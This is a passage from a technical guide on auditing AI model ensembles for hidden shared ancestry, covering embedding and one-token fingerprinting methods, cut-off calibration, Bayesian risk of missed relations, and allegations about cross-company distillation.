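| A | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| B | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) |
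| C | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0) | (0, −0.3) |
| Mean | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Model A's uncentred vector is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and model B's is (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9). To get their cosine similarity, we multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products and divide by the product of the two lengths. That gives 1.50 / √(1.30 × 1.80), or 0.98. The results for all three pairs are:

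| Pair | Cosine, uncentred | Cosine, centred | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A and C | 0.94 | −0.71 | 0.58 |
| B and C | 0.99 | −0.89 | 0.72 |

Before centring, all three models look almost identical, and B and C look closest. After centring, A and B are clearly the closest pair and B and C are the furthest apart. The Euclidean distances give this second ranking with or without centring.

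C is an outlier here because its vectors are short. Embeddings usually have a length of 1, but averaging the embeddings of varied answers gives a shorter vector, so C could be a model whose answers vary a lot. The example shows that centring can change the ranking, but it doesn't show that the new ranking reflects ancestry correctly.

Centred similarities can also be misleading in a small ensemble. The centred vectors for each prompt add up to zero, so the models can't all point in the same direction. If their vectors are equally long, the average cosine is −0.5 for three models and −0.25 for five. A value of zero therefore doesn't mean "unrelated". Replacing one member also changes the mean, which changes the scores of all the other pairs. An auditor can avoid much of this by calculating the mean from a larger, fixed panel of models.

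### LLM DNA

The most fully developed embedding method is LLM DNA. Wu and colleagues begin by treating a model as a function *f* that assigns an output to every possible input *x*. They define the distance between two models *f* and *g* as

*d*(*f*, *g*) = √( Σ *μ*(*x*) · ‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖² ),

where *μ*(*x*) is the probability of encountering input *x*, and the sum runs over all inputs. This is the typical difference between the two models' outputs, with common inputs counting for more. A model's DNA is a short vector *τ* that approximately preserves these distances. More precisely, there must be positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that, for any two models,

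*c*₁ · *d*(*f*, *g*) ≤ ‖*τ*(*f*) − *τ*(*g*)‖ ≤ *c*₂ · *d*(*f*, *g*).

Models that behave alike therefore have similar DNA, and models with similar DNA behave alike. The researchers call the first property inheritance, but the mathematics guarantees only that a small change in behaviour produces a small change in DNA. Whether fine-tuning changes behaviour only slightly is an empirical question, and the paper defines "evolution" as a change that stays within some limit. The definition of DNA doesn't include ancestry, so two unrelated models that behaved alike would also have similar DNA.

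The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that such vectors exist for any finite set of models and can be made by multiplying each model's long vector by a matrix of random numbers. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

Wu and colleagues take 100 prompts from each of six benchmarks, embed one answer from the model to each prompt, join the 600 embeddings and compress the result to 128 numbers. They do this for 305 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The models come from 153 organisations and have between 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The method uses only answers, so it could also work on closed models, but this experiment didn't include any.

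To test whether DNA reveals relationships, the researchers took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right 92% to 93% of the time, depending on the embedding model. Its AUC (the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one) was between 0.98 and 0.99. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related gave an accuracy of 59%.

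Random pairs are an easy test because the two models often differ in age, size and design as well as ancestry. In a harder test that used only models sharing a tokenizer, accuracy fell to between 83% and 87%. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly labeled roughly 30% of the unrelated pairs as related, which is a very high false-positive rate for an auditor.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be real relationships, because Hugging Face's records are incomplete. Wu and colleagues list 15 pairs as undocumented relationships that DNA uncovered. Most pair two Qwen models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which share a product line but not necessarily a family. The list also pairs Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and a small Qwen3 derivative with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models in each of these two pairs come from different developers, and their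 resemblance alone is poor evidence that they are related.

Two later studies tested LLM DNA in less favourable conditions. Han and colleagues used LeaFBench, a benchmark with 13 source models and 149 targets, which include fine-tuned and compressed versions, copies running at different settings and unrelated models. LLM DNA had an AUC of 0.81 and a detection rate of 29% at a false-positive rate of 1%. SetPrint, which needs no training, had a slightly lower AUC of 0.78 but detected 40% at the same false-positive rate. Hu and colleagues, who include two of LLM DNA's creators, tried to identify 115 known checkpoints without knowing the endpoint's settings. Their version, which keeps more detail about each prompt, was right 81% of the time, compared with 74% for LLM DNA.

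#### The family tree

Wu and colleagues also used DNA to draw a family tree. They built it with neighbour joining, a method from biology that repeatedly joins branches to keep the tree's total length small, and placed the root at the midpoint of the longest path. Models from the same product line appear together. The tree also runs from older designs such as Google's Flan-T5 to more recent ones, and from Llama 2 to Llama 3, although the method was not given release dates. Branches for Qwen and Gemma are longer than those for Llama, which suggests that their behaviour changed more between versions.

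The model cards for Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Orca-2-13B name Llama as the base but don't give the version. On a separate map of the DNA vectors, Vicuna lies among the plain Llama models and Orca among those trained for chat, so an auditor would know which Llama models to check first.

The tree is harder to use as evidence about a particular pair. Neighbour joining produces a tree from any set of distances, whether or not the models have a common ancestor. A tree also gives each model a single line of descent, so it can't properly represent a model made by merging two others, or one with a base from one company and a teacher from another. The broad groups look plausible, but the paper doesn't score individual branches against a documented history.

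### How much survives rewriting

Modarres and colleagues studied which features of an answer identify the model that wrote it. They chose one model from each of eight lines, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3 32B, and collected answers to 799 prompts. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the model from a single answer to a prompt that wasn't in the classifier's training data. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

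With plain embeddings, the classifier was right 66% of the time. Subtracting the mean embedding of the eight answers to each prompt raised this to 84%, slightly more than the 81% from combining embeddings with vocabulary, grammar and formatting. The answers covered hundreds of subjects, so removing what the answers to each prompt had in common made the differences between models easier to detect.

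Centring requires the other models' answers to the same prompt. Someone with a single text of unknown origin doesn't have these, so the researchers treat the 84% as a diagnostic result. An ensemble auditor can centre the answers because every member has to answer every prompt.

The researchers then tried to disguise the answers by having another model paraphrase each one in full, then removing the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy with the combined features fell from 81% to 72% with paraphrasing alone, to 67% with the removals alone, and to 56% with both. With centred embeddings, both treatments together reduced accuracy from 84% to 59%. Much of the fingerprint is therefore style, which a vendor could alter with a hidden instruction or a rewriting step, but more than half the answers were still traceable after both treatments.

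These figures only measure how well the classifier recognises known models. The experiment included one model from each line, so it couldn't test whether the classifier would recognise a relative it had never seen. The researchers also compared pairs within the Llama line, where guessing would be right half the time. Centred embeddings distinguished Llama 3.1-8B from Llama 3.1-70B 63% of the time, and Llama 3.1-70B from the later Llama 3.3-70B 73% of the time. Two sizes from the same release were harder to separate than two releases of the same size, so answers may reflect a developer's training recipe at the time as much as any shared weights. Distilled students were fairly easy to tell from their teachers.

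### One-word answers

An auditor can also fingerprint models without embeddings. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner asked 165 models for a random number, letter, word, colour, animal or city, a favourite number or colour, and the result of a coin flip. Ten such tasks in four languages gave 40 prompts, and most models answered each prompt 30 times. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

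Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner compares two models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers. If *P*(*i*) and *Q*(*i*) are the shares of answer *i* from the two models, and *M*(*i*) is the average of the two shares, the divergence is

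½ Σ *P*(*i*) log₂(*P*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*i*) log₂(*Q*(*i*)/*M*(*i*)).

The divergence is 0 if both models give each answer at the same rate and 1 if they have no answers in common. For example, a model that always says "heads" and one that says it half the time have a divergence of 0.31. The distance between two models is their average divergence over the 40 prompts. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, and 0.463 between different models.

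#### Checking identity and family

The auditor accepts that an endpoint runs the advertised model if its distance from a trusted reference is small enough. The equal error rate is 7.3% when the auditor uses all 40 prompts. A cheaper check with 16 prompts and 15 answers to each (240 queries) has an equal error rate of 9.5% and costs at most a few cents. Both error rates come from comparing answers collected in the same way. When the reference came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88.

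*One Sequence Is Enough*, a follow-up by other researchers, gets more information from each request by asking for 294 integers in one answer. It reports identifying the source among 51 known models 92.7% of the time, or 97.1% with four answers. It doesn't test whether the method can recognise a model's relatives.

Bruckner's nearest-neighbour labels identify families with 59.5% accuracy overall, but the results vary widely between product lines. In the table below, precision is the share of models given a line's label that belong to that line, and recall is the share of a line's models that received its label.

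| Product line | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 12 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama | 12 | 88% | 58% |
| Mistral | 16 | 87% | 81% |
| GPT | 21 | 70% | 90% |
| Claude | 12 | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen | 30 | 50% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 46% | 75% |
| Gemini | 11 | 43% | 55% |

In this small sample, every "GLM" label was correct, but only half of the "Qwen" labels were. Auditors will often see the less reliable "Qwen" label, because many developers build on Qwen models or train on their outputs.

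#### Two misleading neighbours

The distance between Writer's Palmyra X5 and Qwen3-235B was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance between two halves of one model's answers. On this test alone, an auditor would conclude that the two endpoints run the same checkpoint. The match doesn't prove this, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask Writer whether they do. Until Writer answers, counting the two models as independent votes would be unwise.

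Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron, the Llama descendant that measured closer to Qwen, had a distance of 0.303 from Qwen models. Bruckner attributes this to heavy post-training that overwrote the base model's habits. An auditor who relied on the nearest neighbour would therefore miss the shared weights in an ensemble that included both this model and Llama 3.3.

Cogito v2.1, which does descend from a DeepSeek model, was at distances of 0.268 to 0.308 from its three nearest DeepSeek relatives. A distance of about 0.3 therefore pointed to the true base model in one case and away from it in the other, so no cut-off on this scale would get both right.

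#### The same model from different hosts

Across Bruckner's 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, the median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for repeated samples and a typical 0.463 between different models. The ten pairs that diverged were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs, but some were closer than different models usually are. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI, for instance, were 0.392 apart. The largest distance was 0.716, between Llama 3.2-3B from Cloudflare and from Parasail.

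These differences are a reason to fingerprint the exact endpoints the ensemble will use. Bruckner doesn't treat them as proof of fraud, since they can have innocent causes.

The method also needs a direct one-word reply, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, along with several flagship endpoints that seemed to do so invisibly. Embeddings of longer answers work better for such models. Hu and colleagues correctly identified 83% of fingerprints from 64 services that they had asked to reason, provided that the reference fingerprints were also collected in reasoning mode.

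### What a family label is worth

A family label based on answers is much more useful when it reports a match than when it doesn't. Take the LeaFBench result for LLM DNA, with a detection rate of 29% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose that the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that two models are related. If the test reports a match, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.29) / (0.2 × 0.29 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 88%.

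If the test reports no match, the probability that the two models are related falls only from 20% to 15%, because the test misses most related pairs. With SetPrint's detection rate of 40%, the probability would be 91% after a match and 13% after no match.

This calculation may make the tests look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that the benchmark's error rates also apply to the auditor's models. The experiments with shared tokenizers suggest that false positives can be far more common among similar models. A match also doesn't show whether the resemblance comes from shared weights, a common teacher, similar training data or the same developer's style.

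A close match is therefore a good reason to ask the vendor for a training record, and to treat the two models as related until the vendor provides one. Labels that name a different family for each member are much weaker evidence, because they don't rule out a shared base. They also can't replace directly measuring whether the members make the same mistakes.

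## Set the confidence floor

An auditor uses two cut-offs to turn the distance between two models' fingerprints into one of three verdicts. If the distance is below the lower cut-off, the verdict is "related". If it is above the upper cut-off, the verdict is "no relation found", and the auditor has cleared the pair. Anything in between is "undecided", as is any pair that the test can't compare properly. The confidence floor is the level of evidence that a pair needs for either "related" or "no relation found".

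"No relation found" is weaker than "unrelated", because it covers only the relations that the test can detect. If the auditor calibrated the test on models with shared weights, for example, a large distance doesn't rule out distillation.

### Why cut-offs from ownership disputes don't transfer

Much of the research on lineage is about ownership disputes, where the worst mistake is to accuse an innocent developer. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) make avoiding that mistake the guiding principle of their tool, which compares published weights. The tool reports a match only if the estimated probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

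For an ensemble, by contrast, clearing a related pair is a worse mistake than wrongly calling two models related. After a false alarm, the buyer loses a useful member or spends some time questioning a vendor, but a missed pair may give one model two votes on every question without anyone knowing. In the earlier example with five members, a single duplicated pair raised the majority's error from 5.8% to 10.4%.

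Suppose the worse mistake is 20 times as harmful as the other one. In an ownership dispute, an accusation is then justified only if the probability that the models are related exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. In an ensemble audit, clearing the pair is justified only if that probability is below 1/21, or about 5%. At a probability of 50%, neither the accusation nor the clearance is justified.

The difference matters most when the evidence is incomplete. SOLAR-10.7B descends from Mistral-7B, but it has 48 layers where its parent has 32, and modelDNA can't yet align models of different depths. modelDNA returned "no match" for the pair, with a note about the different depths. That is a sensible default for a tool that must avoid false accusations, but an ensemble auditor who took it as a clean result would count one family twice. When modelDNA can't compute a measurement, it substitutes the average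 for unrelated pairs, which makes the two models look less related. In both cases, an ensemble auditor should return "undecided". *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another weight test, which has a separate "incompatible" result for models of different dimensions.

The published error rates have the same bias. In Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark, modelDNA made no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, and it recognised all 13 known descendants. False matches matter most to an accuser, but an ensemble auditor cares mostly about missed relationships, and 13 cases are a very small sample for measuring those. A test that missed a fifth of all related pairs would still recognise all 13 about 5% of the time.

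### Calibrating the two cut-offs

An auditor can find suitable cut-offs by measuring pairs whose relationship is already known:

1. Collect related and unrelated pairs, using developers' documentation to establish which are which.
2. Include difficult examples of both kinds.
3. Set some whole families aside for the final test.
4. Measure all the pairs with the prompts, settings and type of endpoint that the audit will use.
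5. Plot the distances of the related pairs and of the unrelated pairs as two separate distributions.
6. Choose the upper cut-off from the related pairs and the lower cut-off from the unrelated pairs.
7. Apply both cut-offs to the families set aside, without adjusting them afterwards.

Unrelated pairs are hard to find. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, so the auditor should use pairs in which each model's developer has documented pretraining it from scratch.

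The difficult examples matter because easy ones make the test look better than it is. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports this problem with a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in a model's text. A cut-off based only on the unmarked model's own text raised too many false alarms on text from people and other models, so the researchers calculated a cut-off for each of four kinds of unmarked text and used the strictest. An ensemble auditor should likewise calibrate on several kinds of related pairs and take the upper cut-off from whichever kind looks most distant. The pairs should include heavily retrained descendants such as Llama-3.3-Nemotron, whose answers look more like Qwen's than Llama's.

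Whole families have to be set aside for the final test because pairs within a family resemble one another. If some Llama derivatives are in the calibration set and others are in the final test, a good result may only mean that the test works for Llama. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of how to identify the models that run coding agents, splits its data further, using separate sets to build the reference fingerprints, develop the detector for unknown models and set the threshold. It then runs the final test on unknown models not used in development.

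#### Choosing the numbers

Let *α* be the share of related pairs that the auditor is willing to clear by mistake. With *m* related pairs in the calibration set, sort their distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position

⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. That distance is the upper cut-off. With 100 related pairs and an *α* of 2%, it is the 99th distance. With fewer than 49 pairs, the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list, so the data can't support an *α* of 2% at all.

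*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) uses the same rule to recognise output from unfamiliar generative models, and proves that the rule keeps the error rate at or below *α*. The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, as if all of them had been drawn from the same pool. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the rule may miss some kinds of related pair much more often than others.

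The average also covers lucky and unlucky calibration sets. To be 95% confident that a particular cut-off clears no more than 2% of related pairs, the auditor needs 149 related pairs, all closer than the cut-off, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. The pairs should be independent. Ten models from one family form 45 pairs, but these provide much less evidence than 45 pairs each drawn from a different family.

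The lower cut-off works the same way, but uses the unrelated pairs and the opposite end of the list. A false-positive rate of 1% needs at least 99 unrelated pairs. The true error rate can be above zero even when a test finds no errors. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) found no false positives in 100 trials on unmarked models, but set its threshold using an upper confidence bound instead of zero. At 95% confidence, that bound is about 3%.

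Suppose that the distances of related pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and that those of unrelated pairs have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Allowing 1% false positives puts the lower cut-off at 0.32, and clearing 2% of related pairs puts the upper one at 0.445. The verdicts are then:

| Distance | Verdict | Share of related pairs | Share of unrelated pairs |
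|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | Related | 69% | 1% |
| 0.32 to 0.445 | Undecided | 29% | 39% |
| Above 0.445 | No relation found | 2% | 60% |

A single cut-off would force the auditor to classify the undecided pairs as related or unrelated. At 0.32 it would clear 31% of related pairs as unrelated, and at 0.445 it would call 40% of unrelated pairs related. If a test separates the two groups so well that the cut-offs come out in the opposite order, the auditor can swap them and still treat the pairs between them as undecided.

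### Why a classifier's confidence isn't enough

A tool's own confidence score may not be a suitable floor. The open-source LLM Fingerprinter, for example, assigns a model to a family based on its answers. According to litemars's *LLM Fingerprinting System*, the tool sends up to 31 prompts in three rounds and skips the remaining rounds once its confidence exceeds a threshold, 0.95 by default. The score is a weighted mixture of three classifiers' outputs.

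A score of 0.95 is a calibrated probability only if labels with that score are right 95% of the time. Combining three classifiers doesn't ensure this, and two features of the design could make the score too high. First, the classifier divides its confidence among a fixed list of families. In the sample report on the project's package page, GPT gets 92.5%, Llama 5.2%, Gemini 1.8% and Mistral 0.5%, which adds up to 100% and leaves nothing for "none of these". Users can add a family, but only if they have sample answers from it.

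The second is early stopping: a model gets several chances to cross the threshold, and the tool stops as soon as it does. If a wrong label had a 3% chance of crossing the threshold in each round, its chance of crossing at least once in three rounds could be as high as 9%.

A confidence floor of 0.95 would be too low for an ensemble even if the confidence scores were perfectly calibrated. If each label is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both labels in a pair are right 90% of the time, and all five labels in a five-model ensemble are right only 77% of the time.

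An auditor can turn scores into probabilities by fitting them to known cases. Hu and colleagues did this when identifying which of 30 known checkpoints was answering, using the distance to the nearest reference and how much closer it was than the runner-up. In a held-out test, the fitted probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by about four percentage points on average. A stricter floor reduced errors but left more queries unanswered. When their method answered 86% of queries, 3.1% of its answers were wrong. When it answered 72%, the error rate was 0.6%, and when it answered 49%, it made no errors. All the queries came from those 30 checkpoints, so these figures don't apply to new models.

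### Models missing from the reference library

New models appear constantly, so an ensemble may well include one that the reference library lacks. A simple test for this problem is to remove a known model from the library and then fingerprint it. Any match the method accepts must be wrong. *AdaptPrint* (2026) runs this test with pools of 12 and 27 models and finds that a stricter threshold rejects more unknown models but also more known ones.

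Hu and colleagues show that a plain distance cut-off can perform badly. When they set it to accept about 95% of fingerprints from known models, it also accepted 82% to 84% of those from models outside the library. A trained detector that also used the runner-up and how well the prompts agreed reduced this to between 52% and 58%. When they lowered the target to 80%, the detector accepted about 18% of fingerprints from unknown models.

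*CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, reports better results with 20 known and five unknown models. Its method detected 79.7% of the unknown models when the target rate for wrongly rejecting known ones was 1%, 89.9% at 5%, and 94.5% at 10%. Raising the target from 1% to 10% reduced accuracy on known models from 98.6% to 89.8%.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. Its method asks a model for random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and uses the departures from true randomness as a fingerprint. The test covered 237 "instances", made by running 25 open models with different temperatures, instructions and levels of numerical precision. With 32 queries and every instance in the library, the method was right 77% of the time.

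The researchers then left 10% of the instances out of the library. To set the threshold without using these instances, they held out known instances in turn and treated them as unseen. The method flagged 41% of the samples from unseen instances, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Out of 1,000 samples, about 96 would come from unseen instances. The method would flag 39 of these, miss 57, and raise about 133 false alarms.

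This test was particularly hard and doesn't quite match what an ensemble auditor needs. For 91% of the unseen samples, the method picked an instance that differed from the true one in a single attribute, such as the temperature. Richardeau and colleagues count it as an error to confuse two instances that run the same weights at different temperatures, but an ensemble auditor would still get the right family. When every unseen instance differed from all the known ones in at least two attributes, the detector's AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The 41% therefore doesn't estimate how often the method would notice an entirely new family.

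These results still make it risky to clear a pair based on family labels. If two members descend from the same base model and that model is missing from the classifier's library, the classifier might match one member to Qwen and the other to Mistral, making them look independent. The auditor should compare the members with each other directly, and should return "undecided" if the only evidence of independence is a family label for a member whose base may be missing from the library.

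### TokenPrint's reference ranges

In TokenPrint, Wu and colleagues compared models' most likely next words and tried to calibrate the similarity scores against documented relationships. They used 32 open models and 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens that appeared in both models' top 20 by the number that appeared in either, then averaged the results.

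On average, pairs of models from the same developer score higher than pairs with no documented relationship and lower than fine-tuned models paired with their bases. But individual pairs vary too much for these averages to serve as cut-offs. Before the correction for shared vocabulary, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model scored only 0.29 against its Llama base. GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B, which OpenAI and Meta pretrained separately on overlapping kinds of text, scored 0.40. Any cut-off low enough to flag the first pair as related would also flag the second. Wu and colleagues therefore present their averages as reference ranges, not as thresholds for individual pairs.

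Leaving out each lineage group in turn gave an AUC between 0.82 and 0.90, so the ranking is fairly stable whichever group is removed. But an auditor can't tell from an AUC how many related pairs a particular cut-off would wrongly clear.

TokenPrint might eventually support an "undecided" verdict. When Wu and colleagues removed a model's true base and its closest relatives from the candidates, the best remaining candidate usually led the next by less than 1%. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the true base is missing. This evidence comes from only five models, and the researchers say that a rule based on it would need a separate validation set.

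The reference ranges apply only if the documented histories are right, pairs without a documented relationship are mostly unrelated, and the new models resemble the 32 in the study, which have 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The endpoint also has to return its top-ranked tokens, not just its finished text.

### A set of possible ancestors

Testing a model against many candidates separately creates another problem. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is about 40% if the errors are independent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, avoid this by testing the candidates together. Their method returns a set of possible ancestors, which can be empty:

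1. Give the same prompts to the target model and all the candidates. For each prompt, record the distance between each candidate's answer and the target's. In the simplest version, this is 0 if the next token is the same and 1 if it isn't.
2. Find the candidate that is closest to the target, relative to the average of the pool and allowing for random variation.
3. For each prompt, shuffle the distances among the candidates, and see how close the closest one now appears. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which a candidate stands out at least as much as the real one did.
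4. If the p-value is at most *α*, move the closest candidate into the set and start again with the rest. Otherwise, stop.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the set contains all the true ancestors with probability at least 1 − *α*. They tested the method on 455 models from Hugging Face, nearly all with fewer than 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors and *α* was 5%, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

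The guarantee is less useful to an ensemble auditor than it sounds, because it assumes independent prompts and holds only as their number grows without limit. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, and coverage could fall short of the target with fewer than about 15,000 to 70,000, depending on the number of ancestors. The shuffling in step 3 limits false positives, where a candidate stands out by chance. It does not limit how often a true ancestor is missed, which becomes rare only with a large number of prompts. An auditor should therefore measure the miss rate on known pairs rather than assume it equals *α*.

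The true ancestors must also be in the pool, and their answers must be the closest to the target's. The proof defines the ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance. Llama-3.3-Nemotron would break this assumption on Bruckner's one-word test. An empty set can therefore mean that the pool lacks the real parent or that retraining has hidden the resemblance.

To use the method on an ensemble, the auditor would test each member against a pool of the other members, likely base models and many unrelated models for comparison. If two members were fine-tuned from the same base, neither is the other's ancestor, so the auditor should also check whether their sets overlap.

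### How much risk remains after a clean test

Whichever test the auditor uses, they ultimately need to know how likely a cleared pair is to be related. This depends on three numbers: the prior *π*, which is the probability before the test that the pair is related, the detection rate *D*, and the false-positive rate *F*. For now, suppose that the auditor clears every pair the test doesn't flag as related.

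A pair is both related and cleared with probability *π*(1 − *D*). It is both unrelated and cleared with probability (1 − *π*)(1 − *F*). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a cleared pair is related is

*π*(1 − *D*) / [*π*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *F*)].

If 200 of 1,000 model pairs are related, a test with a 98% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will clear four of the related pairs and 792 of the unrelated ones. About 0.5% of the 796 cleared pairs are therefore related.

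#### Ten pairs

Suppose that the buyer of a five-member ensemble wants the total risk of a missed relation, across all ten pairs, to stay under 5%. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is enough to keep the risk for each pair below 0.5%. This works even though the pairs aren't independent. (If A shares a base with B, and B with C, then A must share one with C.)

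With a prior of 20% and 1% false positives, the test therefore has to catch about 98% of related pairs. The requirement depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability that a pair is related | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 95.5% |
| 5% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 51% |

The answer-based tests fall far short of 98%. At the same prior and false-positive rate, a pair cleared by LLM DNA still had a 15% risk of being related, and a pair cleared by SetPrint had a 13% risk. Ten cleared pairs would therefore contain an average of 1.5 missed relations with LLM DNA, or 1.3 with SetPrint. With a 20% prior, an auditor can use these tests to label a pair "related" or "undecided", but not to clear it.

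Unit matching, which needs the models' weights, comes much closer for shared ancestry. It detected all 69 related pairs, but that doesn't by itself establish a 98% detection rate, because a test that missed 4% of related pairs would still detect all 69 about 6% of the time.

An undecided band makes the calculation stricter, because the test then clears fewer unrelated pairs. In the formula, 1 − *D* becomes the share of related pairs that the test clears, and 1 − *F* becomes the share of unrelated pairs that it clears. In the bell-curve example these were 2% and 60%, which gives a risk of 0.8% per pair, or up to 8% for the ensemble. Raising the upper cut-off from 0.445 to 0.47 lowers the risk per pair to about 0.5%, but the test then clears only 43% of unrelated pairs. Even if all five members were unrelated, the test would on average fail to clear more than half of the ten pairs, nearly all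 of them because they were undecided.

The auditor can also reduce the risk by lowering the prior, but this requires evidence such as a training record or a weight test. Different vendor names aren't enough. The certificate should state the prior and the reasons for it, because a low enough prior makes any test look adequate. With a prior of 0.5%, a pair would meet the target without being tested.

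## Look for distillation between families

Two members of an ensemble can be teacher and student even if their weights are unrelated. Weight tests can't detect this link, because the student learns the teacher's way of answering, including its methods, phrasing and mistakes. If the teacher's answers treat a repealed law as still in force, the student learns to do the same, and the two can outvote a third member that has the law right.

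Distillation is harder to detect than any other relation between models. A fine-tuned model's billions of weights can be compared with its parent's, but a distilled student shows only its teacher's tendencies, mixed with whatever it learned in its own pretraining. It may also have had several teachers, or a teacher for only one subject. Fingerprints designed to find shared ancestry barely detect distillation. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on distilled students that handle both images and text. The AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing, even for the four methods that use the models' internals.

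### How common the agencies say it is

US security agencies claim that some developers routinely train on other developers' outputs, which would make weak tests for distillation inadequate. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their AI development.

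| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models |
| MiniMax | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| StepFun | Used Claude and GPT-5-series models to improve Step 4 |
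| Z.AI, the maker of GLM | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and also used Claude Opus |

If the allegations are true, an ensemble of Claude, Kimi and Qwen could have one teacher behind all three votes.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry (Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*). China's Commerce Ministry dismissed them as groundless and said that many AI companies, including American ones, use distillation (Associated Press, 2026). The ministry had taken the same position in a July statement, which the research centre CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.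 The two governments disagree about what these companies did, but both describe distillation as widespread.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had published R1, so these two could have contributed only to later updates. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four of the companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, describes such figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. It adds that benchmark scores can't separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation.

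An American company has also openly trained a model on a Chinese model's outputs. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's answers, Inkling may have indirectly picked up some of Claude's habits.

In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American developers subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. An auditor who sends thousands of repetitive prompts from a new account may be mistaken for a distiller, and would then be fingerprinting altered answers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing. It makes sense to tell the provider about the audit in advance.

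### Easy to tell apart, but not independent

An auditor might hope that a student would at least sound like its teacher. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the two had written an answer, in three pairs where guessing would be right half the time:

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 75% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 99.6% |
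| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 78% |

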